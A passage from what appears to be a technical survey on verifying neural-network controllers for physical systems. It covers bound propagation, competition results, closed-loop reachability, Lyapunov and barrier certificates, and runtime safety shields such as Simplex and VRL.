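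Neither technique solves the memory problem in branch and bound, where the weights use little of the memory. α-CROWN has a separate slope variable for each combination of neuron, output property and case that the GPU is processing. In a test with the 256 × 6 network, the weights took up about 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory, and the extra communication added 4 megabytes. A larger image network had 95 megabytes of weights and more than 4 gigabytes of slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes between GPUs. They also reduced peak memory from 1.5 gigabytes to 0.2 by processing 512 cases at once instead of 4,096, but smaller batches mean more rounds.

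In the test with 262,144 neurons, peak memory use was about six times the size of the weights. The weights of the 4.14-billion-parameter robot policy would take up 16.6 gigabytes in single precision, so at the same ratio, calculating bounds once would need roughly 100 gigabytes, a little more than two of the GPUs in these experiments have together. The ratio could be quite different for another architecture, but memory alone probably does not rule out calculating bounds for a network this large. It is much less likely that the bounds would be tight enough to be useful.

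### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 programs and 24 regular sets, with 3,373 problems in total. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

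A selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows how loosely success depends on size:

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
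| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |

α,β-CROWN solved all of the verification problems for VGG16, the largest network, but only 62% of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer. The transformers' developers had already made them shallower and narrower than usual to make verification easier. These results suggest that robot policies built on transformers with billions of parameters will be hard to verify.

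These rates also depend on how the problems were chosen. The transformer set excludes properties that a standard verification method could prove easily. α,β-CROWN did about as badly on a set of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, at 38 out of 60. But its organisers chose 18 of those 60 problems because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds.

Another verifier, ACT, reported that all 200 properties of the transformers hold. That may be correct, but the set contains few or no properties that are known to fail, so a program that always answered "holds" would get the same score. Soundness is a concern in the competition, as eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer.

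### A small region or the whole operating range

VGG16's perfect score is less surprising because each problem concerns robustness to small changes in a single image, affecting between one and all 150,528 of its input values. A controller's operating range covers a much larger share of its network's input space.

Katz and colleagues measured the effect of the region's size on one of the ACAS Xu networks. They chose a point and proved that the network gives the same advisory for all inputs within a certain distance of it:

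| Largest change to each input | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 seconds |
| 0.025 | 221 seconds |
| 0.05 | 1,331 seconds |
| 0.075 | 4,344 seconds |
| 0.1 | 14,560 seconds |

A region ten times as wide took about 2,400 times as long, although the network was the same.

A small region helps in two ways. First, it leaves fewer neurons undecided. If x in the two-neuron policy lies between 4 and 5 instead of between −2 and 8, both neurons are active throughout. The linear formulas are then exact and give c = x − (x − 2) = 2, so neither neuron needs to be split.

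It also tightens the bounds for the neurons that remain undecided. The upper line in CROWN is farthest above the ReLU at v = 0, where the gap is −lu / (u − l). For h₁ in the original example, the gap is 2 × 8 / 10 = 1.6. If both ends of the range move ten times closer to zero, the gap shrinks by the same factor. In a deep network these improvements accumulate across layers, because tighter bounds in one layer mean fewer undecided neurons in the next.

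Dividing the whole operating range into small regions and proving each one separately is rarely practical, because the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs had a range of 1, it would take 50 regions with a radius of 0.01 to span each input, and 50⁵, or about 312 million, to cover the whole range. At six seconds each, the proofs would take 59 years on one machine, although modern verifiers are much faster and use large regions where they can.

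The safety certificate problems in the 2026 competition are closer to what controller safety requires, because their properties must hold for every state within fixed limits. Three verifiers solved all 12 problems. But each network has at most 4,000 parameters, which cover the certificate, the control policy and a model of the physical system, while the smallest architecture of Zhu and colleagues has about 49,000 for the policy alone. Another set of 80 problems, about the stability of a small flying robot, uses a network of only 275 parameters. Two verifiers solved all 80, and the next best solved 9.

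A camera-based controller can be verified with fewer inputs if it is connected to a second network that generates the image from a few numbers. One set of problems in the competition uses this method for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The second network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two values that stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and nine verifiers solved all 60 problems, each of which covers one part of the aircraft's range of positions and headings. The proofs apply only to images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

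## What does the feedback loop with a physical system add to the cost of a proof?

A network that always steers an aircraft back towards the centre line of a taxiway may still steer too hard and send it off the other side. A proof about single commands cannot rule this out, because each command changes the position from which the network computes the next one. Some closed-loop verification methods follow this cycle through a fixed number of steps. Others look for a condition on a single step that, if it holds throughout a region, keeps the system safe forever. The computation required depends on the number of state variables and sometimes the number of time steps, as well as the size of the network.

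### Following the loop step by step

Reachability analysis proves safety for a limited time. At each time step, the program:

1. encloses all the possible current states in a simple shape, such as a box;
2. bounds the commands that the policy can give for those states, using CROWN or a similar method;
3. passes the states and commands through the dynamics and encloses the results in a new shape;
4. checks that the new shape contains no unsafe states, then starts again from there.

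Each enclosure is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged shape. The one-variable system from earlier shows how fast the excess can grow. Its next value is 1.1x + c, where the command c is −0.3x, limited to between −2 and 2. The safe set runs from −30 to 30. Near zero, the next value is 0.8x, so x shrinks toward zero by 20% at every step.

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. Then 1.1x lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and c lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Adding the two ranges gives −1.4 to 1.4 for the next value, although the true range is −0.8 to 0.8. Repeating the calculation gives:

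| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.8 | ±1.4 |
| 5 | ±0.33 | ±5.4 |
| 10 | ±0.11 | ±20.3 |
| 13 | ±0.05 | ±33.6 |

At step 13 the computed range extends beyond the safe set and the result is "unknown", even though the real deviation has shrunk almost to zero. The calculation treats the state and the command as independent, so it allows for x = 1 together with c = 0.3, but the policy outputs 0.3 only when x = −1.

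Linear bounds solve this particular problem. If the program bounds c to within 0.05 of −0.3x, then the next value is within 0.05 of 0.8x. Each step turns a range of ±r into ±(0.8r + 0.05), so the range settles at ±0.25 and never leaves the safe set. This is why linear bounds like CROWN's are more useful in a loop than plain ranges.

The shape of the enclosure causes another kind of growth. Imagine a system with two state variables that rotates every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. A square of starting states stays the same size, but an upright box around the tilted square has to be √2 times as wide, and the next step rotates that larger box. After 20 steps the box is 1,024 times as wide as the true set. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls this compounding looseness the wrapping effect.

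Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds on both the dynamics and the network, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting each variable's range into four gives 16 pieces for two variables, 4,096 for six and almost 17 million for 12. The program has to follow each piece through every time step.

### Star sets and OVERT

A better shape than a box can reduce the need for splitting. NNV, the tool of Tran and colleagues, uses star sets. A star set has a centre p, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients a₁ to aₘ. It contains every state of the form:

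x = p + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ

To apply a layer's weights and biases, the program transforms the star's centre and vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. This step is exact, so a rotation causes no wrapping. When a ReLU neuron is undecided, the exact method splits the star in two, while the approximate method keeps one star and adds a coefficient with its own constraints. Both methods make the description longer as the analysis goes on.

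OVERT, the method of Sidrane and colleagues, reduces looseness by computing boxes less often. It first replaces each curved function in the dynamics, such as the sine in the pendulum's equation, with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. The dynamics then have the same piecewise linear form as a ReLU network, so the whole loop can be written as a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1 and record whether each undecided neuron is active.

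The program can keep the constraints for several time steps together and compute a box only at the end, by finding the minimum and maximum of each state variable. That takes two optimisations per variable, so this part of the computation grows linearly with the number of state variables instead of exponentially. However, each additional step adds another copy of the network to the optimisation problem, so OVERT computes quick one-step boxes most of the time and a tight box every 5 to 20 steps.

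In one test, a pendulum policy with 50 neurons had to keep the angle above a limit for 25 steps. One-step boxes alone were too loose to prove this, but OVERT's combined approach proved it in 99 seconds. NNV ran for 483 seconds without proving it, and its sets were up to 1,000 to 10,000 times as large. On a cart with a rotating weight, controlled by 75 neurons, OVERT took 232 seconds and NNV did not finish within 12 hours. By the eighth step, NNV was tracking nearly two million sets, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the ReLU neurons. This is odd, because they report using NNV's approximate method, which should not need to split sets. They also had to adapt NNV to discrete time themselves, so the comparison may understate its performance.

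The number of neurons had a large effect on OVERT's running time. With 300 neurons instead of 75, the cart proof took more than 18 hours, roughly 280 times as long. By contrast, the proof for a cruise controller with six state variables over 55 steps took only 1.24 times as long as the proof for a 100-neuron pendulum policy with two state variables over 25 steps. Searching directly for an unsafe run instead of computing boxes cut the 300-neuron proof to under nine minutes. But five steps of a 300-neuron policy can still require 1,500 variables with values of 0 or 1, and five steps of a million-neuron policy could require five million.

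### The 2026 ARCH competition

The annual ARCH competition tests verification tools on a shared set of neural control systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 systems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). These systems run in continuous time, but the policy usually issues a command at each clock tick and holds it until the next. The tools must therefore also bound the states the system can reach between commands. Two of the tools, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, do this with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error margin. CROWN-Reach combines these polynomials with CROWN's linear bounds, which preserves the link between state and command.

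The table shows how long three of the tools took for successful proofs. The neuron counts and numbers of control steps follow from the system descriptions.

| System | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 500 | 50 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
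| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not listed | 500 | 227 s, reduced initial set | no proof | no proof |

At this scale, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. The unicycle's controller has more than twice as many neurons as the quadrotor's, but all three tools verified the unicycle in about ten seconds or less. The quadrotor is difficult because it has 12 state variables, six of which can vary at the start. CROWN-Reach divided four of those six ranges, which split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces, and took almost an hour. CORA represents sets of states with a different shape, the polynomial zonotope, and was about 100 times faster.

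JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only for an initial set 100 times narrower than the full one in each of the six variables, and that proof took about ten seconds. Covering the full set would require 100⁶, or a trillion, pieces of that size. At ten seconds each, the proofs would take more than 300,000 years on one machine.

The cart-and-pole problem has only four state variables, but its policy issues a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that these frequent steps make the results too loose. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in every dimension, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume. No tool has solved the docking problem, which has simple dynamics but a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

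Even the successful proofs cover small initial sets. The unicycle starts more than ten units from its goal, but each of its position coordinates can vary by only 0.05. The results also depend on how the tools model the loop. The fourth tool, immrax, models the policy as updating its command continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification under this model, although the other three tools proved that it satisfies it when the command changes every 0.05 seconds.

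The set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach is now much faster on several of them. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. CROWN-Reach's developers write that its bound calculation can scale to very large networks, but the competition does not test this.

### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Training can tighten a policy's bounds, so the policy's size does not determine how loose they are. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained policies to be verifiable over a fixed number of steps, K. They represented the dynamics as a ReLU network too, so that K steps of the loop formed one deep network that α,β-CROWN could analyse. The bounds become looser as K grows because each added step makes this network deeper.

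Their method starts with one step and gradually increases the number. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective whenever the computed range of states overlaps an unsafe region. For an obstacle between positions a and b, and a computed range from l to u, the penalty is:

max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle lies between 5 and 6 and the computed range is 3 to 5.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The penalty falls to zero once the upper end of the range drops to 5. Training therefore changes the policy until the verifier's bounds, and not just the simulated runs, avoid the obstacle. The method also stores regions that came close to failing and returns to them, since a change that helps at step 20 could invalidate the proof for step 5. If one policy cannot cover every initial state, the method trains several and assigns each to part of the initial set.

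Wu and colleagues verified safety on five driving and drone tasks for up to about ten times as many steps as earlier methods. Their guarantee applies to the neural model of the dynamics, so if engineers have fitted that model to data, the proof does not automatically carry over to the real machine. Sidrane and colleagues point out this limitation for learned models in general.

A navigation task in the 2026 ARCH competition isolates the effect of training. A robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Two policies have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned by standard reinforcement learning, while the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The times for a proof were:

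| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no proof | 33 s |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the second policy. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 640 pieces for the first policy and 25 for the second. This is a large gain for a network of 128 neurons, but it is not known whether the gain would be as large for a network of millions.

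A simpler technique is to penalise large weights during training so that many become zero. Sidrane and colleagues retrained a 75-neuron policy this way and found a significant speedup, though they tried it on only one network.

### Certificates for unlimited time

All of these proofs cover only a fixed number of steps. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that the safety of a cruise controller should not depend on the length of the trip. Proving safety for all time requires an invariant set, and a certificate is a function that defines one.

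A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like a height. It must satisfy two conditions around a target state x*, such as the upright position of a pendulum:

V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x

V(next state) < V(x) for every state x other than x*

Since V always decreases, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, provided that no step jumps out of the region where the conditions hold. If this set contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever. The conditions also imply stability, meaning that the system settles at the target.

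A barrier certificate B proves safety without requiring the system to settle. In one common form, B is zero or negative at every initial state and positive at every unsafe state, and if it is zero or negative now, it must still be zero or negative after the next step. The states where B(x) ≤ 0 then meet all three conditions that Zhu and colleagues list for an invariant set.

Finding such a function by hand is difficult, and there is no general method for nonlinear systems. Researchers therefore often train a second neural network as the certificate, together with the policy. The trained certificate might be wrong at some states, so a verifier has to check its conditions at every state in the region. When the verifier finds a violation, the training program can add that state to its data and train again.

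The verifier must bound the policy, the dynamics and the certificate together. In the one-variable system, take V(x) = x² and consider values of x between 5 and 6. If the program bounds each part separately, c lies between −1.8 and −1.5, and 1.1x lies between 5.5 and 6.6. The next value is then between 3.7 and 5.1, so its square can be as large as 26.01. The current value of V can be as small as 25. V might therefore appear to increase by 1.01, and the check fails. Combining the formulas first gives:

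V(next state) − V(x) = (0.8x)² − x² = −0.36x²

This is never above −9 in the given range, so V clearly decreases.

The same principle applies to neural networks, although they rarely simplify so neatly. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to write the whole condition as one computation graph, a chain of elementary operations that includes the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. α,β-CROWN then bounds the graph, splitting the region into smaller boxes of states wherever the bounds are inconclusive.

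Such a proof has to check only one step, however long the system runs, but it has to check that step across the entire region. The amount of checking can therefore grow quickly with the number of state variables. One example in the tutorial has two state variables, each between −2 and 2. Covering this region with boxes of side 0.1 would take 1,600 boxes, and six variables with the same range would take about 4.1 billion. Branch and bound uses larger boxes where it can, but *Hyperlyve* (2026) still describes complete verification of this kind as often requiring too much computation to be practical for complex systems with more state variables. It instead divides the certificate network into its linear regions and checks the conditions in each one.

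V decreases by less and less as the system approaches the target x*, so even a tiny error in the bounds makes the check inconclusive near the target. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) instead proves that a linear approximation close to the target is stable, then uses the solver dReal for the rest of the region. Its example system, a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, has three state variables.

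In continuous time, V has to decrease at every instant, so the condition involves the derivatives of the certificate network. Verifiers for ordinary networks had no good bounds for these derivatives, and earlier work mostly relied on general solvers such as dReal, which scale badly with network size. On the 75-neuron cart policy, for example, dReal took three and a half hours to prove what OVERT proved in 79 seconds. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) added good derivative bounds to α,β-CROWN for networks with smooth activation functions.

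Another way to reduce the work is to design the certificate so that some of its conditions hold automatically. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that guarantee V(x) > 0 away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. A further procedure enlarges the proven region without retraining. The paper leaves systems with more state variables to future work.

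The largest published proofs of this kind are still small. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that related work on safety for unlimited time had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. The certificate problems in the 2026 network verification competition have at most 4,000 parameters. The competition's stability problems can be easier than a complete proof, which would have to cover the whole region. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, took random parts of the region for a small flying robot and adjusted their size to suit the time limit.

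### VerSAILLE: one proof for the physics, another for the network

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, starts with a control envelope, which specifies the commands allowed in each state. The first step is to prove that every controller that follows the envelope keeps the system safe forever. This proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal system for reasoning about programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations, and it covers continuous motion exactly, without Euler's method. It then remains to prove that the network gives an allowed command in every state in the envelope's invariant set. The method needs neither a trained certificate nor a step-by-step calculation.

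A robot in a corridor makes a simple example. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, place it at a distance p from a wall and let it choose a forward velocity v at least once per second, up to a maximum of 10. The envelope allows any velocity from 0 to 10 that is no greater than p, since the robot then cannot reach the wall before its next decision. The invariant set is p ≥ 0. Now take a controller that uses the formula:

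v = 10 − 100/(p + 10) = 10p/(p + 10)

For p ≥ 0, this is between 0 and 10, and it is never greater than p because 10/(p + 10) is at most 1. These two checks prove that the robot never hits the wall, however long it runs.

For a real network, a verifier does the checking, but most network verifiers accept only linear formulas, and envelopes often contain nonlinear ones, such as a braking distance that depends on the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which divides the problem into pieces with linear conditions and uses OVERT to bound the curves with straight lines. If a verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original formula. The network is a single linear formula within the linear region around that counterexample, so the exact check involves only the network's inputs, not its neurons.

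They tested this on networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The analysis covered intruding aircraft in level flight up to 8,000 feet above or below, with six to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. Two of the eight networks were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the network first told the pilot to climb and then to descend sharply, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Listing all of a network's unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours and produced up to 49,428 regions.

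The ARCH competition includes a similar problem with smaller networks of 100 neurons. The tools finished in under a second, but their proofs cover only ten seconds and starting heights within a four-foot range.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons. Time steps do not affect the cost at all, but neurons and inputs do. In the worst case, the running time grows like

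2^(M + N + 2^I)

where M is the number of elementary conditions in the specification, N is the number of neurons and I is the number of inputs. One more neuron can double the time. Going from three inputs to four adds 8 to the exponent, which multiplies the time by 256. In practice the method is much faster than this, but the formula gives little hope for a network with millions of neurons.

VerSAILLE also depends on having a suitable envelope. Control theorists have proved envelopes for aircraft, cars and some other systems, and recent methods can construct some automatically. For a new robot, someone may have to develop one from scratch, but the same envelope can then be used for any number of networks. The method can also expose problems that testing misses. One controller for steering an airship performed very well on average in random winds, but verification showed that it was unsafe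 across large parts of its input space.

### Rounding and sensor errors

VerSAILLE's original proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a small rounding error can make the robot in the corridor unsafe. At the wall, p = 0 and the formula gives exactly v = 0. If rounding changes v to 0.000001, the robot moves into the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because this robot can only stand still or move forwards, and a small error in every cycle would eventually carry it into the wall.

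Teuber and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as a game. The controller chooses a command, and an opponent then changes it by up to a fixed amount. An envelope is robust if the controller can always choose a command that remains safe whatever the opponent does. The forward-only envelope is not robust, but allowing the robot to reverse as well makes it robust to small enough errors.

The controller then needs a safety margin. With v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5 when p = 0. Suppose the distance sensor reads 0.25 too high and the velocity is also 0.25 too high. The velocity is then 9.5 − 100/10.25 + 0.25, or about −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall, but very slowly.

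The same idea works for neural networks, at a moderate cost:

| Network | Neurons | Exact arithmetic | With bounded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous commands | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min |
| Cruise control, three possible commands | 256 | 59 s | 1 min |
| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min |

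The original envelope for continuous cruise control was not robust, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues had to revise the envelope before they could verify the network.

A separate program then generates code that implements the network and keeps its rounding errors within the proven limit. This took one and a half to two hours per network. Verification time typically depends on the number of neurons, but code generation time depends on the number of parameters, and the continuous cruise controller has over 12,000. For large networks, code generation could also become a serious obstacle.

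### Cameras

A policy that uses a camera adds another problem, because the physical model predicts the next position of the car or aircraft but not the next image. One solution is to combine the policy with the image-generating network from the taxiway problems and use the pair in the loop in place of an ordinary policy. The analysis then has to bound the neurons of both networks, and the values that describe the surroundings can change at every step. As in the taxiway problems, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

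The other solution is to leave the image out. The policy receives an estimate of the state, and the proof allows for any error in that estimate up to a fixed limit, just as the robot in the corridor tolerated a distance reading that was wrong by 0.25. This keeps the problem small, but it assumes that the vision system's error never exceeds the limit, even in fog or glare. Tests can support that assumption but cannot prove it for every possible image.

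## How can a shield guarantee safety without analysing the policy?

In the Simplex design, a shield checks each command as the policy gives it and replaces the command if necessary. It therefore does not have to account for every command the policy might give, as network verification and closed-loop verification do. Its guarantee depends on a backup controller and an invariant set, so the guarantee is the same for a policy of any size.

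### The proof

Write F(s, c) for the state that follows state s under command c. Suppose that engineers have found a backup controller b and a set of states S with these properties:

1. S contains no unsafe states;
2. S contains all the initial states;
3. if s is in S, then so is F(s, b(s)).

The shield follows the Simplex switching rule: it sends the policy's command c if F(s, c) is in S, and b(s) otherwise.

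The system then never leaves S. It starts in S by property 2. Suppose it is in S at some step. If the shield sends c, it has calculated that F(s, c) is in S. If it sends b(s), the next state is in S by property 3. The next state is in S either way, so by induction every later state is too. By property 1, none of these states is unsafe.

This proof uses the policy only as the source of c, so it doesn't depend on the policy's weights, layers or training, and it would still hold if c were a random number. A shield that works for a policy with ten neurons therefore works for one with ten million, as long as the larger policy produces its command before the next clock tick. The shield also doesn't need the network's parameters, which Shi and colleagues point out is useful when the policy is another company's proprietary product.

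The guarantee holds even while the policy is changing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used shields to protect systems during training, when a policy tries out commands to see what happens. Finding b and S and knowing F remain difficult.

### VRL: a linear backup and a polynomial barrier

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that constructs b and S automatically. Shi and colleagues call it VRL, after "verifiable reinforcement learning" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper.

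The backup controller is a linear formula. For the pendulum, with angle η and angular velocity ω, it has the form:

b(s) = θ₁η + θ₂ω

VRL chooses θ₁ and θ₂ so that the formula imitates the neural policy. It starts with both at zero and simulates the pendulum under the formula. At each state, it also runs the policy and records the squared difference between the two commands, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It then tries shifting the two numbers slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and moves them towards whichever gave the better result. With the original limit of 90 degrees, the search found b(s) = −12.05η − 5.87ω.

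To find S, VRL looks for a barrier certificate, in this case a polynomial E of degree 4 or less:

E(s) = a₁η⁴ + a₂η³ω + a₃η²ω² + … + a₁₅

The 15 coefficients are unknown, and they must satisfy three conditions:

E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s

E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every step from s to s′ under the backup controller

As with the barrier certificates described earlier, S is the set of states where E(s) ≤ 0.

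Each condition requires some polynomial to be never negative, or always positive, in some region. A solver can prove this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. For example, 2x² − 2x + 1 is never negative because it equals x² + (x − 1)². VRL uses a solver to search for coefficients that allow the polynomial to be written this way. If the solver finds none, the backup may still be safe, but VRL has no proof of it.

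One linear formula is often not enough for all the initial states. When the solver fails, VRL picks an initial state, considers only a region around it, and halves that region until it finds a formula and a barrier that work there. It then searches for an initial state outside every set it has proved safe so far. If it finds one, it repeats the process from this counterexample. The loop is not guaranteed to finish, although it did on all 15 benchmark systems.

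VRL needed two rounds to build a backup for the Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, x and y. It first found the formula 0.39x − 1.41y, whose proven set contains the states where a matching polynomial is zero or negative. At the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2, that polynomial is about 1,129, so the state lies outside the set. Starting from there, VRL found a second formula, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose polynomial is about −164 at the same state. Together, the two sets contain every initial state. The combined backup uses the first formula in the first set and the second formula in the rest of the second set. Each formula keeps the system inside its own set, so the union of the two sets is invariant.

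At runtime, the shield predicts the next state under the policy's command and evaluates the polynomials at that state. If at least one polynomial is zero or negative, the shield accepts the command.

### Results on 15 systems

When Zhu and colleagues tightened the pendulum's angle limit to 23 degrees, it needed three formulas, or branches. In simulation, 60 of 1,000 runs became unsafe without the shield and none did with it. The shield intervened only 65 times in five million steps. With the 30-degree limit, 41 runs were unsafe without the shield, which intervened 414 times and again prevented every violation.

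The shields prevented all the violations on the other systems too. Synthesis, the construction of the backup and its barrier, took between 41 and 1,217 seconds on a desktop computer, and the shields added between 2.03% and 21.31% to the running time. The table shows six of the 15 systems, with 1,000 runs each.

| System | State variables | Unsafe runs without shield | Interventions | Branches | Synthesis | Overhead |
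|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68 s | 2.03% |
| Suspension | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 41 s | 8.71% |
| Pendulum (23°) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 3 | 1,107 s | 9.65% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 4 | 998 s | 5.62% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 1 | 1,217 s | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 1 | 618 s | 21.31% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the oscillator's high overhead to its many interventions. The size of the shield's polynomial probably matters too, because the shield evaluates it at every step but intervenes in less than 2% of them. About 74% of the oscillator's interventions prevented a command that was unsafe. On the eight-car platoon, every intervention did, and there were many because the policy often gave another unsafe command straight after a correction.

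Even if the backup is safe on its own, the system needs the neural policy for performance. The cart and pole took an average of 681 steps to settle with the shielded policy and 1,913 with the backup alone. The self-driving car took 146 and 514 steps, respectively. The shielded policy was faster on all 15 systems.

### Where the policy still matters

A larger policy does slow synthesis, because VRL runs the network at every simulated state. On the simpler benchmarks, these runs took up most of the synthesis time. A dense network uses each of its weights once per run, so the time per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. One run of the 4.14-billion-parameter robot policy would take at least 84,000 times as much arithmetic as one run of the pendulum policy. This growth is inconvenient, but far milder than the exponential growth in network verification.

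The proof does not require the backup b to resemble the policy, so imitation is optional. However, imitation should make interventions rarer, and it can make a good backup easier to find. Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a linear controller for a pendulum directly, with the command limited to between −1 and 1, and failed. When they used the neural policy as a guide, they quickly found one that worked.

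They also trained larger networks, with 1,200 and 900 neurons in the hidden layers and about 1.1 million parameters, then changed the physical system without retraining. With a pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the policy failed 77 times in 1,000 runs, and VRL built a new shield in 581 seconds. With a longer pole on the cart, building the shield took 239 seconds. These times are shorter than those for the smaller networks on the original pendulum and cart, but the new shields needed only one branch each, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of network size. Still, VRL can build a shield for a network with a million parameters in minutes, while training one of these networks took at least 1,500 seconds.

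### The growth of the polynomial

The number of coefficients in E depends on the number of state variables, n. To form a term of degree 4 or less, share out four units of degree among the n variables and one spare slot for unused units. For η²ω, two units go to η, one to ω and one to the spare slot. There are C(n + 4, 4) ways to do this, and C(n + 8, 8) for degree 8:

| State variables | Example | Terms, degree 4 | Terms, degree 8 |
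|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | Cart and pole | 70 | 495 |
| 16 | Eight-car platoon | 4,845 | 735,471 |
| 18 | Oscillator with filter | 7,315 | about 1.6 million |
| 60 | Robot with 30 joints | 635,376 | about 7.4 billion |

A lower degree saves time but may not be able to describe a suitable set. With degree 2, VRL found no barrier for the pendulum or the self-driving car within two hours, whereas verification with degree 4 took less than 25 seconds. On the eight-car platoon, degree 2 took 173 seconds, degree 4 took 540 seconds, and degree 8 exceeded the two-hour limit.

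Higher degrees allow a larger set S and so leave the policy more freedom. In a test on the pendulum, going from degree 4 to degree 8 reduced interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. The counts in this test are far higher than in the main experiment, so only the comparison between degrees is informative. On the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the overhead from 7% to 27%.

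### Hundreds of state variables

*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) avoids the polynomial. Its method applies to systems with linear dynamics and bounded random noise. It computes about ten linear backup controllers from the dynamics instead of imitating the policy. Each comes from a standard technique, the linear-quadratic regulator, with slightly different settings.

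VRL switches between its formulas according to where the system is, but this method switches according to the time. It chooses a controller for the first 100 steps, another for the next 100, and so on. For any such schedule, each step has the form:

next state = T × (current state) + noise

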